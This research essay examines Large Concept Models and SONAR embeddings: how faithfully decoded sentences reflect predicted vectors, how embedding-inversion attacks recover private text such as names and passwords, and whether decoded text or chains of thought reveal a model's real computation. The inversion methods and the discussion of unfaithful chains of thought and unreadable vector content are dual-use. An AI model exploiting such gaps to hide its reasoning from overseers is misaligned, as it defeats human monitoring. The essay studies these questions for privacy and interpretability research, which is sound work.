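Shardlow's simplification network had a single hidden layer and, like the Base-LCM, learned by minimizing squared error. Its final error was $3.65 \times 10^{-5}$ per entry, which over 1,024 entries corresponds to a distance of about 0.19. On Wikipedia articles, the average errors of the Base-LCM and the diffusion LCMs were between 0.23 and 0.32. The LCMs had a harder task, since a next sentence is less predictable than a simplification.

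On the ASSET test set, the decoded text averaged a US school grade level of 8.3, almost the same as the 8.2 of the human simplifications. Its meaning was less accurate, with a BLEURT score of 0.59, against 0.72 for a conventional sequence-to-sequence model and 0.73 for GPT-3.5. BLEURT here compares the output with simplifications written by people, so the scores of those two systems are a fairer comparison than the round-trip score of 0.92.

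Some failures were obvious. One German output, describing a goal, repeated the phrase "to explore nature" three times in a row. Other outputs were well-formed sentences with the wrong content. A German sentence described an online museum that covers German history from the mid-19th century to the present, but the output described a museum *from* the 19th century. An English sentence described Ophelia, a moon of Uranus, as an elongated object whose major axis points towards the planet, but the output described it as "the large object with an axis that points to Uranus".

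The last two examples keep the important words but change the relations between them. A reader who checked only whether the text was fluent and on topic would accept both.

### Video

Qiu and colleagues built V-SONAR, which turns a video into a SONAR-style embedding. It passes eight frames through an existing vision model and combines the results into 1,024 numbers. They trained it to match the embeddings of captions, using squared error as the loss. The training data was first about 12 million images, then about 2 million videos, and finally a smaller set of videos whose captions people had checked.

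The study's best results used Omnilingual SONAR and its decoder. On PE-Video, a collection of short clips with detailed captions, the decoded vectors scored 39.0 BLEU, while the best vision-language model in the comparison scored 30.0. The human captions scored at least 81 after being encoded and decoded.

The video vectors look like averages of possible captions. If a network predicts averages, the variance of its predictions plus its average squared error should equal the variance of the targets. For PE-Video, the variance of the predictions is 0.70 and the squared error is about 1.39, which add up to 2.09. The paper gives the variance of the caption embeddings as 2.22 in one place and 1.83 in another, so the sum is about right. If the video vectors are averages, they carry roughly a third of the variation between captions, yet the decoder turns each of them into a specific description.

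Qiu and colleagues checked whether those descriptions match the vectors. They re-encoded each decoded caption and compared the resulting vector with the video's, which comes close to measuring the re-encoding gap. The average cosine similarity was 0.689, slightly above the 0.666 for the human captions. They conclude that decoding causes negligible drift.

The human captions are a lenient standard, though. A similarity of 0.689 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the vector and the embedding of the text meant to express it. The decoder may not be at fault, since there may be no sentence closer to an average of many captions. If so, the decoded caption is more specific than the vector because the decoder has supplied some of the detail.

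A second check used the decoded captions to search for the original videos. The right video came first in 82.5% of cases, compared with 87.0% for human captions. The decoded captions therefore contain enough information to tell most clips apart, though some details can still be wrong. For example, one clip apparently shows people pulling on a rope in a field, and another model called it tug of war. V-SONAR's caption began with a group of men "dancing in a white shirt" and ended with a moving truck.

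The decoder was also insensitive to how the vectors were arranged. When Qiu and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the training of a simpler version, the variance of the video vectors rose from 0.48 to 1.74. They suspect that this moved the vectors away from the region the decoder was trained on. Yet caption BLEU fell only from 38.9 to 38.6, so the captions alone would barely have revealed the change.

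### Video vectors inside an LCM

Qiu and colleagues next aligned V-SONAR with the original SONAR space and gave the resulting vectors to Meta's 7B LCM, which had trained only on English text. Without further training, the LCM could caption short clips and summarize longer ones, though less well than the best vision-language models. For a picture of a motorcyclist, it described "a man riding a red-colored bike on a red-colored motorbike", then added a rug, a bridge and a roof. In another case, the decoded output was only the phrase that marks the end of a response.

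V-LCM is the same LCM after fine-tuning on images and videos with instructions. It described the first picture as a man riding a red motorcycle on a mountain. Fine-tuning changed the LCM but not the decoder, so the earlier muddle must have come largely from the predicted vector. V-LCM still produced grammatical sentences that were wrong, including one about a large building "walking near the corner of a street".

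One of their experiments directly tested whether decoded text can replace the vector. They cut videos of one to five minutes into short segments and had the original LCM summarize them in two ways. In the first, the LCM received the video vectors. In the second, they decoded each vector into a caption, re-encoded the caption and gave the LCM the new vector.

The summaries from the original vectors had higher ROUGE-L scores than those from the re-encoded captions for short, medium and long videos. Their scores also stayed stable as the videos got longer, while scores for the re-encoded captions declined. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the video vectors contain visual information that the captions leave out, and that the LCM uses it.

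Alternatively, decoding may have introduced false details, and encoding a caption of several sentences as one vector may have lost some true ones. The experiment doesn't separate missing information from added errors. Either way, the decoded captions were not an adequate substitute for the vectors. But these vectors came from a video encoder, and text decoded from an LCM's own predictions may leave out less.

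### Brain recordings

Landau and colleagues had the weakest input signal. They used more than 62 hours of recordings of the magnetic fields of one person's brain, made while the person listened to Sherlock Holmes stories. Their network predicted the embedding of each sentence the person heard, and an existing inversion model turned the prediction into text.

Of the three embeddings considered for this task, SONAR reproduced sentences best, with a BERTScore of 0.98 against 0.89 for ADA, the eventual choice. SONAR's main disadvantage was that its embeddings depend strongly on sentence length. Length had a correlation of 0.82 with the main directions of variation in SONAR's space, compared with 0.43 for ADA. A network could therefore get fairly close to a SONAR target by predicting the sentence's length while capturing little of its meaning.

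They also tested how each space responds to noise. SONAR scored 0.90 and ADA 0.93 on what they call *soft reversibility*, which measures how regularly the quality of the text declines as noise increases, not how slowly. The average over many sentences can also decline smoothly even when each sentence fails suddenly, if the sentences fail at different noise levels.

The text decoded from the brain recordings scored 0.830 on BERTScore. When Landau and colleagues replaced the recordings with noise, the score was still 0.819, so almost all of the apparent similarity came from the inversion model and from what the network had learned about the stories in general. The gap was wider on cosine similarity between ADA embeddings, where the real recordings scored six percentage points higher than noise, so the predictions contained some information from the brain.

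The outputs show why a control is necessary. For "That will do", the system produced "Yes! That's cool". For a sentence announcing a chapter of *A Study in Scarlet*, it named Sherlock Holmes and Arthur Conan Doyle correctly but added a publisher, William H. Hardy. It turned a sentence about a lone sentinel on a rock into one about a charred cliff near Melbourne.

An LCM gets a much clearer input than this, and its predictions are probably far better, but a similar control would be easy to run. Researchers could give the LCM the beginning of a different document on the same topic, decode its prediction and score the text against the original document's next sentence. If the score barely dropped, most of the apparent match would come from the topic and the decoder's tendencies, not from the LCM's prediction for that particular document.

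## What research on recovering text from embeddings shows

The inversion model that Landau and colleagues applied to brain recordings comes from privacy research. Companies keep embeddings of emails, medical notes and other documents in searchable databases, often on another firm's servers, and many assume that nobody can turn the embeddings back into text. Researchers test this assumption with *embedding inversion*, which means trying to recover a text from its embedding alone. SONAR's decoder has the same task, so this research suggests how much a single pass through a decoder misses.

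### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced vec2text, which treats inversion as a search. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $e$ the target embedding, the aim is to find the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the target:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text starts with a guess and improves it:

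1. A network called the inverter writes a text from the target embedding.
2. The encoder embeds that text.
3. A second network, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. It writes a new text.
4. The program returns to step 2 with the new text.

For their main test, Morris and colleagues trained both networks on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, an encoder built for search. They trained the corrector on the inverter's guesses, each paired with the correct text. In the most thorough version, the program tracks several candidate texts at once and accepts a new one only if its embedding is closer to the target embedding.

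One passage described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen and called him just "an artist". The second had the right year and profession, but the wrong day and town. The third had every fact right and lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the passage exactly.

| Method | BLEU | Exact copies | Cosine similarity to target |
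|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% | 0.96 |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
| 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 | 92.0% | 0.99 |

The 92% exact-recovery rate depends heavily on passage length. With OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-ada-002, the full method recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly, but only 8.0% of passages that averaged 81 tokens.

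Correction helps because decoding a vector is guesswork, but each guess can be encoded easily and exactly. The difference between the guess's embedding and the target vector is evidence of what is still wrong. The inverter makes only one attempt and gets no such feedback. Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector that never received the guess's embedding. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. In 20 rounds, the loop recovered 50.0% of texts when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

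Generating many first guesses and keeping the one with the closest embedding worked far less well, raising BLEU from 31.9 to 34.5 at best.

### What later tests changed

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the networks that Morris and colleagues had released. They reproduced the main result, with 94.0% exact copies. With 50 corrections but no parallel candidates, they got 59.1% rather than the original 40.6%, so the figures for this simpler version are less stable.

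Each network worked best on texts as long as those it had trained on. The released network for ada-002, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly. Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% using a separate, unreleased network for short passages.

Results on unfamiliar collections only partly matched those from 2023. BLEU was almost unchanged at 95.1 on short questions from Quora, but it fell from 22.8 to 8.6 on biomedical texts of about 127 tokens and rose on a fact-checking collection about climate. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used different versions of the network and smaller samples.

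They also tested vec2text on passwords, which contain much less ordinary language for a network to rely on. From ada-002 embeddings, it recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. From GTR-base embeddings, it recovered none. A network could hardly guess a hard password from its knowledge of English, so the 4% it recovered is good evidence that an embedding can hold arbitrary strings. This is relevant to reference numbers and identifiers, which SONAR's decoder easily loses.

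Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new vec2text networks for GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long, with at most five corrections and a single candidate. These are the shares of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

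| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The search was much shorter than in the earlier studies, so these rates don't contradict the 92%. But recovery depended strongly on the type of text, even at equal length. Rewording an instruction while keeping its meaning lowered the exact recovery rate for all three encoders. The rewordings may have been less like the network's training data, or several phrasings may have had similar embeddings, but Elaasar and Lopes can't separate these two explanations.

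The rate for health-related instructions may be high because many of them begin with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a network can complete with little information from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes ran no control without the embedding, and they didn't count errors in names or numbers. BERTScore was above 87 out of 100 for all prose, but such a score can mean little, since replacing the recordings with noise in the brain-recording study still gave about 82.

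### Inversion without training for each encoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of networks for every encoder. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, avoid this by having an ordinary language model write the text token by token and checking its progress against the target embedding. At each step the model proposes many continuations. The program embeds them with a freely available encoder and uses a simple linear map to estimate where they would lie in the target encoder's space. It sends some of them to the target encoder to improve the map, then keeps the ten best. A candidate's score combines two quantities:

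$$\text{score} = Z(\text{language model}) + c \cdot Z(\text{cosine similarity to target})$$

$Z$ puts both on a common scale, and $c$ grows as the map becomes more accurate. The first term keeps the text grammatical and the second keeps it close to the target.

On web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 25.6 on ROUGE-L, and the embeddings of the texts it recovered had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the target embeddings. With a stronger free encoder, these figures rose to 29.3 and 0.77. Vec2text scored only 8.3 on ROUGE-L in the same comparison, but Kim and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 pairs of texts and embeddings instead of millions, so this is weak evidence of how well vec2text performs when fully trained.

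Zero2Text's outputs are closer to paraphrases than to copies. In one example, the original text describes BACnet as a communication protocol "mainly used" in the building automation and HVAC industry. The recovered text reproduces the unusual name but omits HVAC and calls BACnet the "most widely used" protocol in the building industry, which the original doesn't claim.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a network that recovers text without ever embedding its guesses. The network starts with every token hidden, then fills in and revises all positions together over eight passes. It got up to 81.3% of tokens right on 32-token texts, but it still has to be trained on two million texts for each encoder.

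According to the comparison in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known attack needs either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Neither is an obstacle for SONAR, because Meta released the encoder and anyone can use it to produce as many pairs as they like. A trained corrector is therefore the obvious choice for accuracy. A method like Zero2Text could still be useful as a second check, since its language model was never trained on SONAR and shouldn't share the SONAR decoder's biases.

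### Information present and information recovered

Morris and colleagues tested several methods on the same GTR embeddings. One method, which *ctELM* (2026) describes as feeding the embedding to GPT-2 in place of the first token, scored 1.0 BLEU. Vec2text scored 31.9 with its first guess and 97.3 with the full loop. A researcher who had tried only the GPT-2 method might have concluded that the embeddings contained almost no information about the wording.

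On clinical notes with invented patient names, vec2text recovered 10.8% of full names in its first guess and 89.2% after correction, so the vectors contained most of the names that the first guess missed.

A poor decoding by SONAR is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the vector. Like vec2text's inverter, SONAR's decoder generates text in one pass, without a step to check and correct it. It has a large advantage over the inverter because Meta trained it together with the encoder, but it still reproduces fewer than one in a hundred 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the rest a correction loop would recover. For Omnilingual SONAR, Janeiro and colleagues at Meta froze the finished encoder and trained the decoder further, and they mention models that predict sentence embeddings as a reason decoding matters.

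The gain might be smaller than with GTR because the difference between "warned" and "cautioned" in SONAR's space may be too small for a corrector to use.

A researcher can check whether SONAR's vectors preserve a specific detail without using an inverter. For example, to find out whether they distinguish 300 families from 800, one can encode both sentences and measure the distance between the vectors. No decoder could tell the sentences apart if their vectors were identical. If the vectors are clearly different, they preserve the distinction, and when a decoder confuses the sentences, the error comes from the decoder.

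### Close embeddings, different texts

A recovered text can contain errors even when its embedding closely matches the target. The second guess about Nabo Gass had the wrong birthday and the wrong town, but its cosine similarity to the target was 0.99. The average similarity for the 81-token passages was also 0.99, though 92% of the recovered texts contained at least one error.

Earlier work had found pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common. Morris and colleagues saw no sign of this in their tests, where texts with very similar embeddings nearly always had high BLEU scores too. But a text can have a high BLEU score and still contain a wrong date, so this finding is less reassuring for someone who relies on the facts in a sentence.

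When the target embedding is exact, these near misses needn't prevent recovery of the original sentence. That sentence's embedding is at distance zero from the target, so a thorough search should eventually rank it above any sentence with a different embedding. If the target is slightly wrong, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the target is at distance $\delta$ from the right sentence's embedding. Another sentence's embedding may then be closer to the target, but by the triangle inequality, only if it is less than $2\delta$ from the right sentence's embedding.

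How often it does depends on the kind of error. If the error is random noise spread evenly over SONAR's 1,024 dimensions, very little of it points towards any particular rival. The rival wins only when the part of the noise that points towards it is longer than half the distance $D$ between the two sentences, and that part has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1024}} = \frac{\delta}{32}$$

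A rough estimate of $\delta$ for the noisiest LCM that Barrault and colleagues trained is 0.155. If the error is random, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.005, and a rival 0.03 away would win about once in 1,000 cases. If the error is systematic, a rival up to 0.31 away could win, which is about the distance between two random video captions.

### Targets that no text produced

Random noise severely degraded vec2text's reconstructions, although this calculation makes it look harmless. When Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry of GTR's embeddings, search quality fell by only 2%, but BLEU fell to 13% of its former value. Seputis and colleagues saw the same pattern, and also found that rounding each entry to eight bits cut BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection without changing search quality.

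The corrector seems to be the weak point. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, studied a setting in which the encoder adds fresh noise to every embedding, including those of the guesses, so even a perfect guess's noisy embedding differs from the target by about 0.39. A corrector trained on clean embeddings will treat this difference as an error in the text and may make a correct guess wrong.

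Their remedy is to estimate the clean embedding first. They train a denoising network $h$ without any clean examples, by minimizing

$$\lVert h(y) - y \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\text{div}\,h(y)$$

where $y$ is the noisy embedding and $\sigma$ the noise level. The first term keeps the output near $y$. The second, the divergence, penalizes the network for passing small changes in its input on to its output. For random noise of known strength, a theorem by Stein shows that this equals the average squared distance to the clean embedding, apart from a constant. With denoising added, BLEU was about two and a half times that of vec2text on the same noisy embeddings. Much of the text had survived the noise, and the standard corrector just couldn't get at it.

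Recovering text from an LCM's predicted vectors is harder. A researcher can encode guesses with SONAR without adding noise, but nobody knows the noise level of a predicted vector, and part of its error may not be noise at all. Privacy researchers start from the embedding of a real text, so a correct answer exists even when they fail to find it. A predicted vector may not be the embedding of any text, in which case the search will return the nearest sentence it can find.

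That sentence can mislead, however closely it matches the predicted vector, if the vector doesn't represent any single continuation. Take the LCM that predicts (0.5, 0.5), halfway between a repair at (1, 0) and an evacuation at (0, 1). Both sentences are 0.71 away. If "Crews repaired the line as residents left" has the embedding (0.6, 0.6), it is only 0.14 away, so the loop would choose it. The decoded text would then report both events, although the model had learned to predict one or the other.

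If a search scores text only by its closeness to the embedding, a garbled string may also score higher than any proper sentence. Kim and colleagues guard against this with the language-model term in their score. Wang and colleagues found that an existing search-based method was fairly robust to noise but often produced text that was hard to read. For an LCM, giving more weight to fluency makes the text reflect what people usually write more and the prediction less.

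### Running the loop on an LCM's predictions

A correction loop for an LCM would need no change to the model. For each predicted vector $\hat{x}$, a program could do the following:

1. Decode $\hat{x}$ with the SONAR decoder.
2. Encode the text with SONAR and measure its distance from $\hat{x}$, which is the re-encoding gap.
3. Generate alternatives, encode them and keep the closest.
4. Repeat until the distance stops falling, then print the text with the remaining distance beside it.

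The simplest source of alternatives is the decoder, which can produce several versions of the same sentence. This helped little with GTR, but it may help more with SONAR, whose decoder starts closer to the target. A trained corrector would be stronger. It could be trained on real sentences and the SONAR decoder's versions of them, with noise added to some of the embeddings to prepare it for imperfect predictions.

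The program should also print the other candidate sentences closest to the predicted vector, with their distances. If a sentence about 300 families is at a distance of 0.050 and one about 800 families is at 0.051, the reader knows not to rely on the number. The decoder's first output alone would not show this uncertainty. A reader who doubts a particular detail could also change the number or add "not" and check which version is closer to the predicted vector.

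A large remaining distance could mean that no sentence lies near the vector or that the search failed to find one. Running the same loop on embeddings of real sentences of similar length and type would show how often the search fails when an answer exists. Starting the search from several different texts would also help, because runs that all end at the same sentence have probably found the closest one. If they end at different sentences with similar distances, the vector may not correspond to any single sentence.

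In Kim and colleagues' tests, vec2text called the encoder an average of 3,144 times per text, so a 20-sentence document would need about 63,000 calls. That is manageable with a local copy of SONAR for a study of a few hundred documents, but too slow for reading an LCM's output as it appears. Reranking ten versions of each sentence would take only 200 calls for the same document.

No published study appears to have run such a loop on an LCM's predictions. Barrault and colleagues decoded and re-encoded the predictions once, to measure how far the text was from the real next sentence. Qiu and colleagues did the same with video vectors, to check for drift. In *SONAR-LLM*, training compares the decoded text with the true next sentence and doesn't re-encode it. The closest precedent is the brain-recording study, which used a vec2text-style correction loop on predicted ADA embeddings. It still produced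 fluent sentences with invented details, so the loop alone doesn't prevent such errors when a vector contains little information.

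## Whether the decoded text reports what the model computes with

Even if a correction loop found the sentence that best matched each vector an LCM predicted, the next prediction might still depend on something the sentences leave out. The network might also have reached its vectors through steps that the sentences don't describe.

### The path from one sentence to the next

Barrault and colleagues define an LCM by the probability of each sentence vector given the vectors before it, $p(x_n \mid x_{<n})$, with no text in the definition. Their estimate of the computation required also lists SONAR encoding, prediction and decoding, in that order.

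The layout of Meta's public code fits this order. mimir-lcm's *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B* describes a model that runs on that code, and its usage example imports the sentence generator from Meta's LCM package and installs SONAR as a separate package. The generator could still call SONAR between sentences, so the layout alone doesn't prove this order. A direct check would be to generate a document twice from the same random noise, once with the decoder removed. If the decoded text is never fed back into the model, the two runs will produce identical vectors.

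In the Two-Tower design, the predicted vector goes into the contextualizer along with the earlier ones. The denoiser works only on the current sentence and has no access to the steps that refined the previous one. The finished vector is therefore the only result of one prediction that reaches the next. This helps a reader because the intermediate results of an argument worked out over several sentences have to pass through vectors that a decoder can translate.

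The text may not express everything in those vectors. Suppose a predicted vector points mostly towards "Crews repaired the line" but has a component towards an evacuation, and the decoder writes only about the repair. The LCM makes its next prediction from the vector, so the following sentence may mention buses for evacuees, and the reader won't know why.

Meta's training does little to make an LCM store useful information that the decoded text omits. During basic training, the context contains only embeddings of real sentences. The program compares each predicted vector with its target and then discards the prediction, so extra information in it raises the loss and can't improve any later sentence. Whatever the text omits is therefore more likely to be a by-product, such as a trace of a second likely continuation, than a stored intermediate result. This argument would no longer hold if developers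 trained an LCM on documents it had generated, for example by rewarding correct final answers, because information stored in one vector could then help later sentences and improve the score.

### Written chains of thought

A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a token-based model writes before its answer. Unlike an LCM's decoded sentences, these steps are part of the model's input, so anyone who has the model, the prompt and the text can recompute every internal state the model had available. Doing the same for an LCM requires the vectors, so a researcher who wants to study a generated document later should save them as well as the text. The vectors take up about two kilobytes per sentence.

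If a user changes a number in a written chain of thought and lets the model continue, the model works with the new number. But changing a number in an LCM's decoded text has no effect unless the user encodes the edited sentence and puts the new vector into the context.

Text also limits how much information a token-based model can pass on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so a 15-token sentence can carry at most about 250 bits. A SONAR vector can hold 16,384 bits, though an LCM probably uses only a small part of that.

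A chain of thought can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions with and without written steps. On Blocksworld, a planning task with stacked blocks, writing out the steps raised accuracy from 36.8% to 84.3%. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, it raised accuracy only from 76.7% to 77.5%, a difference of four questions out of 500. A correct ProsQA answer is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the steps it wrote.

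One of their examples shows a more direct mismatch. The question is why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options include seeing the fish and catching fish. The last step of the written chain gives seeing the fish as a primary motivation, but the model answers "catching fish". An earlier step supports that answer, so the model may have relied on that step and ignored the last one. A single example can't show how often this happens.

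### Few intermediate steps to read

Most sentences that people decode from an LCM are part of its answer. When the 7B model summarizes an article, it outputs only the summary, with no sentences beforehand about what to include. Barrault and colleagues argue that this kind of summarization requires some form of understanding and reasoning. If they are right, much of that reasoning takes place before the model produces its first output vector.

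Barrault and colleagues report no tests of multi-step mathematics or logic, where intermediate results would be easier to identify and check. They also expect such tasks to be difficult for a diffusion LCM. Token-based models learn by raising the probability of the right token relative to all the others. The researchers consider this critical for multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics, but continuous diffusion has no equivalent.

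The closest thing to a visible intermediate step is the *plan concept*, a vector that describes what the next part of a document should contain. Barrault and colleagues tested it in a variant called the Large Planning Concept Model. For training data, they split documents into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and had Llama-3.1-8B write a short topic description for each. This produced about 320 million paragraphs, or 30 billion tokens. The model learned to predict a *break concept* at the end of a paragraph, then a plan, then the sentences that follow.

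They compared the planning model with a One-Tower LCM of the same size, trained on the same documents without breaks or plans. After fine-tuning both models to write stories, they removed the breaks and plans from the output and used Llama-3.1-8B to rate the stories' coherence from 0 to 5. The planning model averaged 2.82, and the model trained without plans averaged 2.74.

The difference is statistically significant but only about an eighth of the standard deviation of the scores. The judge agreed only moderately with human ratings, at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote the topic descriptions, so it might favour text organized around them.

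The gain in coherence doesn't establish that the model followed its plans. Learning where paragraphs end might improve coherence on its own, and Barrault and colleagues report no version with paragraph breaks but no plans. Replacing a plan about power repairs with one about school closures would test this directly. If the next paragraph changed to match, the decoded plan would be a useful report of something the model uses, though it would describe only a topic and not an argument.

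### Replacing the vector with its text

The same kind of intervention can test ordinary sentences. If the decoded text contains everything that matters for the next step, replacing the predicted vector with the embedding of that text should make no difference. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Give the LCM the beginning of a document and let it predict a vector $\hat{x}$.
2. Decode $\hat{x}$ and encode the resulting sentence.
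3. Generate 20 next sentences with $\hat{x}$ in the context, each from different random noise.
4. Generate 20 more with the re-encoded vector in its place.
5. Compare the two groups.

Comparing single continuations wouldn't be enough, because a diffusion LCM can write different sentences from exactly the same context. The *energy distance*, a standard statistic for comparing two groups, takes this variation into account:

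$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert A-B\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert A-A'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert B-B'\rVert$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are two continuations from the original vector, and $B$ and $B'$ are two from the re-encoded one. If continuations are 0.20 apart on average, both within and between groups, $E$ is zero. If the average distance between groups is instead 0.23, $E$ is 0.06. To see whether chance could produce such a value, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the 40 continuations into two random groups and recompute $E$ each time.

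The researcher should run the test with and without guidance, which could make a small effect look larger.

If replacing a sentence's vector with its re-encoded text doesn't change the LCM's continuations, the LCM may have used only what the text expresses, or it may have ignored the sentence. Inserting the vector of an unrelated sentence would distinguish these cases. If that does change the continuations, the text is an adequate substitute for the vector in that document, at least for the next sentence. The test should also continue for several sentences, since a missing detail might matter only later.

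A difference between the groups would show that the text can't replace the vector, but not that the vector contains hidden reasoning. The decoder may have changed 300 families to 800, in which case a better decoding should remove the difference. The LCM may also react to any small change in its context. To test for this, the researcher could move $\hat{x}$ in a random direction by the length of the re-encoding gap. If the random move has the same effect, the difference is weak evidence about what the text omitted.

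No published study appears to have run this test on an LCM's own predictions. Qiu and colleagues made a similar comparison between video vectors and re-encoded captions, but those vectors came from a video encoder. Researchers could run the test without training an LCM, because they can download the weights of mimir-lcm's 1.6B Two-Tower model.

### A similar comparison with GPT-2

Hwang and colleagues made much the same comparison with a different model. They adapted GPT-2 to predict the embedding of each reasoning step, then ran it on the same problems in two ways. In one, they decoded each predicted vector into text and re-encoded that text before the next step. In the other, they passed the vector on directly, as an LCM does.

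They tried several kinds of embedding. *Semantic* embeddings represent a single step and are the closest to SONAR's. For *contextual* embeddings, the encoder also reads the question and the earlier steps. Besides ProsQA and Blocksworld, the tasks were CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with re-encoded text and then with the vector passed on directly:

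| Embedding | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Contextual | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Contextual, with contrastive loss | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Semantic in, contextual out | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |

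The clearest results are on GSM8K, where replacing the vector with its text raised accuracy by more than nine points for semantic embeddings. The decoder reproduced 98.5% of real GSM8K steps exactly, so little was lost in encoding and decoding them. Converting the predicted vectors to text removed mostly error, which improved accuracy. Hwang and colleagues also found that artificial noise did less damage when the program decoded and re-encoded each step. A substitution test on an LCM could therefore find a large difference even if the vectors contained nothing useful beyond the text.

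The last row isn't a fair comparison because that model was trained on semantic embeddings as input, and passing on its contextual outputs gave it a different kind of vector.

On ProsQA, by contrast, passing on the vector was slightly better with all four embeddings, by 1.2 to 2.4 points, or six to twelve questions out of 500. None of these differences is convincing by itself, especially as the table gives each model's best test score across its saved versions. But Hwang and colleagues offer a plausible reason for a real effect, which is that a solver benefits from tracking several possible states at once, and a vector can combine them while a sentence describes only one.

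Coconut, an earlier method that gradually replaces written steps with the model's hidden states, scored 97.0% on ProsQA. Its training feeds those states back into the model, so the model can learn to store information in them for later use, which ordinary LCM training doesn't allow.

These results don't transfer directly to LCMs. Hwang and colleagues' models kept the question as ordinary text, and their training encouraged predicted vectors to decode into the right sentence, so their vectors probably matched the decoded text more closely than an LCM's do.

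### What happens within one prediction

A predicted vector doesn't show how the network computed it. If an LCM predicts "Power returned" after a sentence about a repair, a researcher could change that sentence to say that the crew abandoned the repair. If the LCM still predicts "Power returned", it probably didn't infer this from the repair.

A Large Concept Model can do a lot of computation between one visible sentence and the next. For each sentence, the 7B model runs its five contextualizer layers once and its 14 denoiser layers 40 times, for a total of $5 + 40 \times 14 = 565$ layers in sequence. A token-based model with 32 layers runs 480 for a 15-token sentence, but it produces a visible token after every 32.

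In each of those rounds, the LCM's denoiser estimates the clean embedding, and the SONAR decoder could turn that estimate into text. Decoding every estimate would give up to 40 versions of one sentence, but Barrault and colleagues don't report what the estimates decode to.

These versions would probably show one sentence taking shape, not the steps of an argument. In the example with a repair and an evacuation, the estimate moves gradually from the midpoint towards the repair. The decoder might write a blend of the two at first and then repeat the repair sentence for many rounds, which would make the gradual movement look like a sudden decision. Anyone who decodes the estimates should therefore also plot their distance from the final vector.

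The denoiser is also trained on each noise level separately, so it isn't trained to leave information in the noisy vector for a later denoising round. This makes it less likely that the rounds form a hidden chain of reasoning.

The first estimate could also help show how much the likely continuations varied. When the input is pure noise, the best estimate is the average of all likely continuations. If the final vector is far from that average, the LCM probably had many different continuations available, and the decoded sentence is best read as one of several possibilities. This measure would be approximate, because Meta starts generation from weaker noise than the LCM saw in training and guidance shifts the estimates. It would also need an estimate made without guidance.

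To find out when the LCM settles on a sentence, a researcher could stop after round 20, add a little noise to the vector and finish the remaining rounds, then repeat this many times. If nearly every run ended with a sentence about a repair, the LCM would have settled on the repair by round 20. If half the runs ended with an evacuation instead, the LCM would not yet have settled at round 20, regardless of what the estimate at that point decoded to.

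### Decoding a model's hidden layers

Each round in turn runs through the denoiser's individual layers. Hwang and colleagues built SentenceLens, a tool that feeds the outputs of their GPT-2 model's hidden layers directly into its sentence decoder.

One question asks why someone would take a bus to work, and the correct option is "commute". Before the first output sentence, layer 20 decoded to a sentence about commuting to work. The output sentence mentioned only reaching a destination, but the final answer was "commute". Hwang and colleagues see this as a sign that the correct answer can appear early in the process.

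However, layers 19, 21 and 22 decoded to sentences about travelling, and "travel" was another option. Someone who read these layers before seeing the answer could easily have predicted the wrong one. Both words were also in the question, so their appearance in a hidden layer doesn't show that the model had chosen either.

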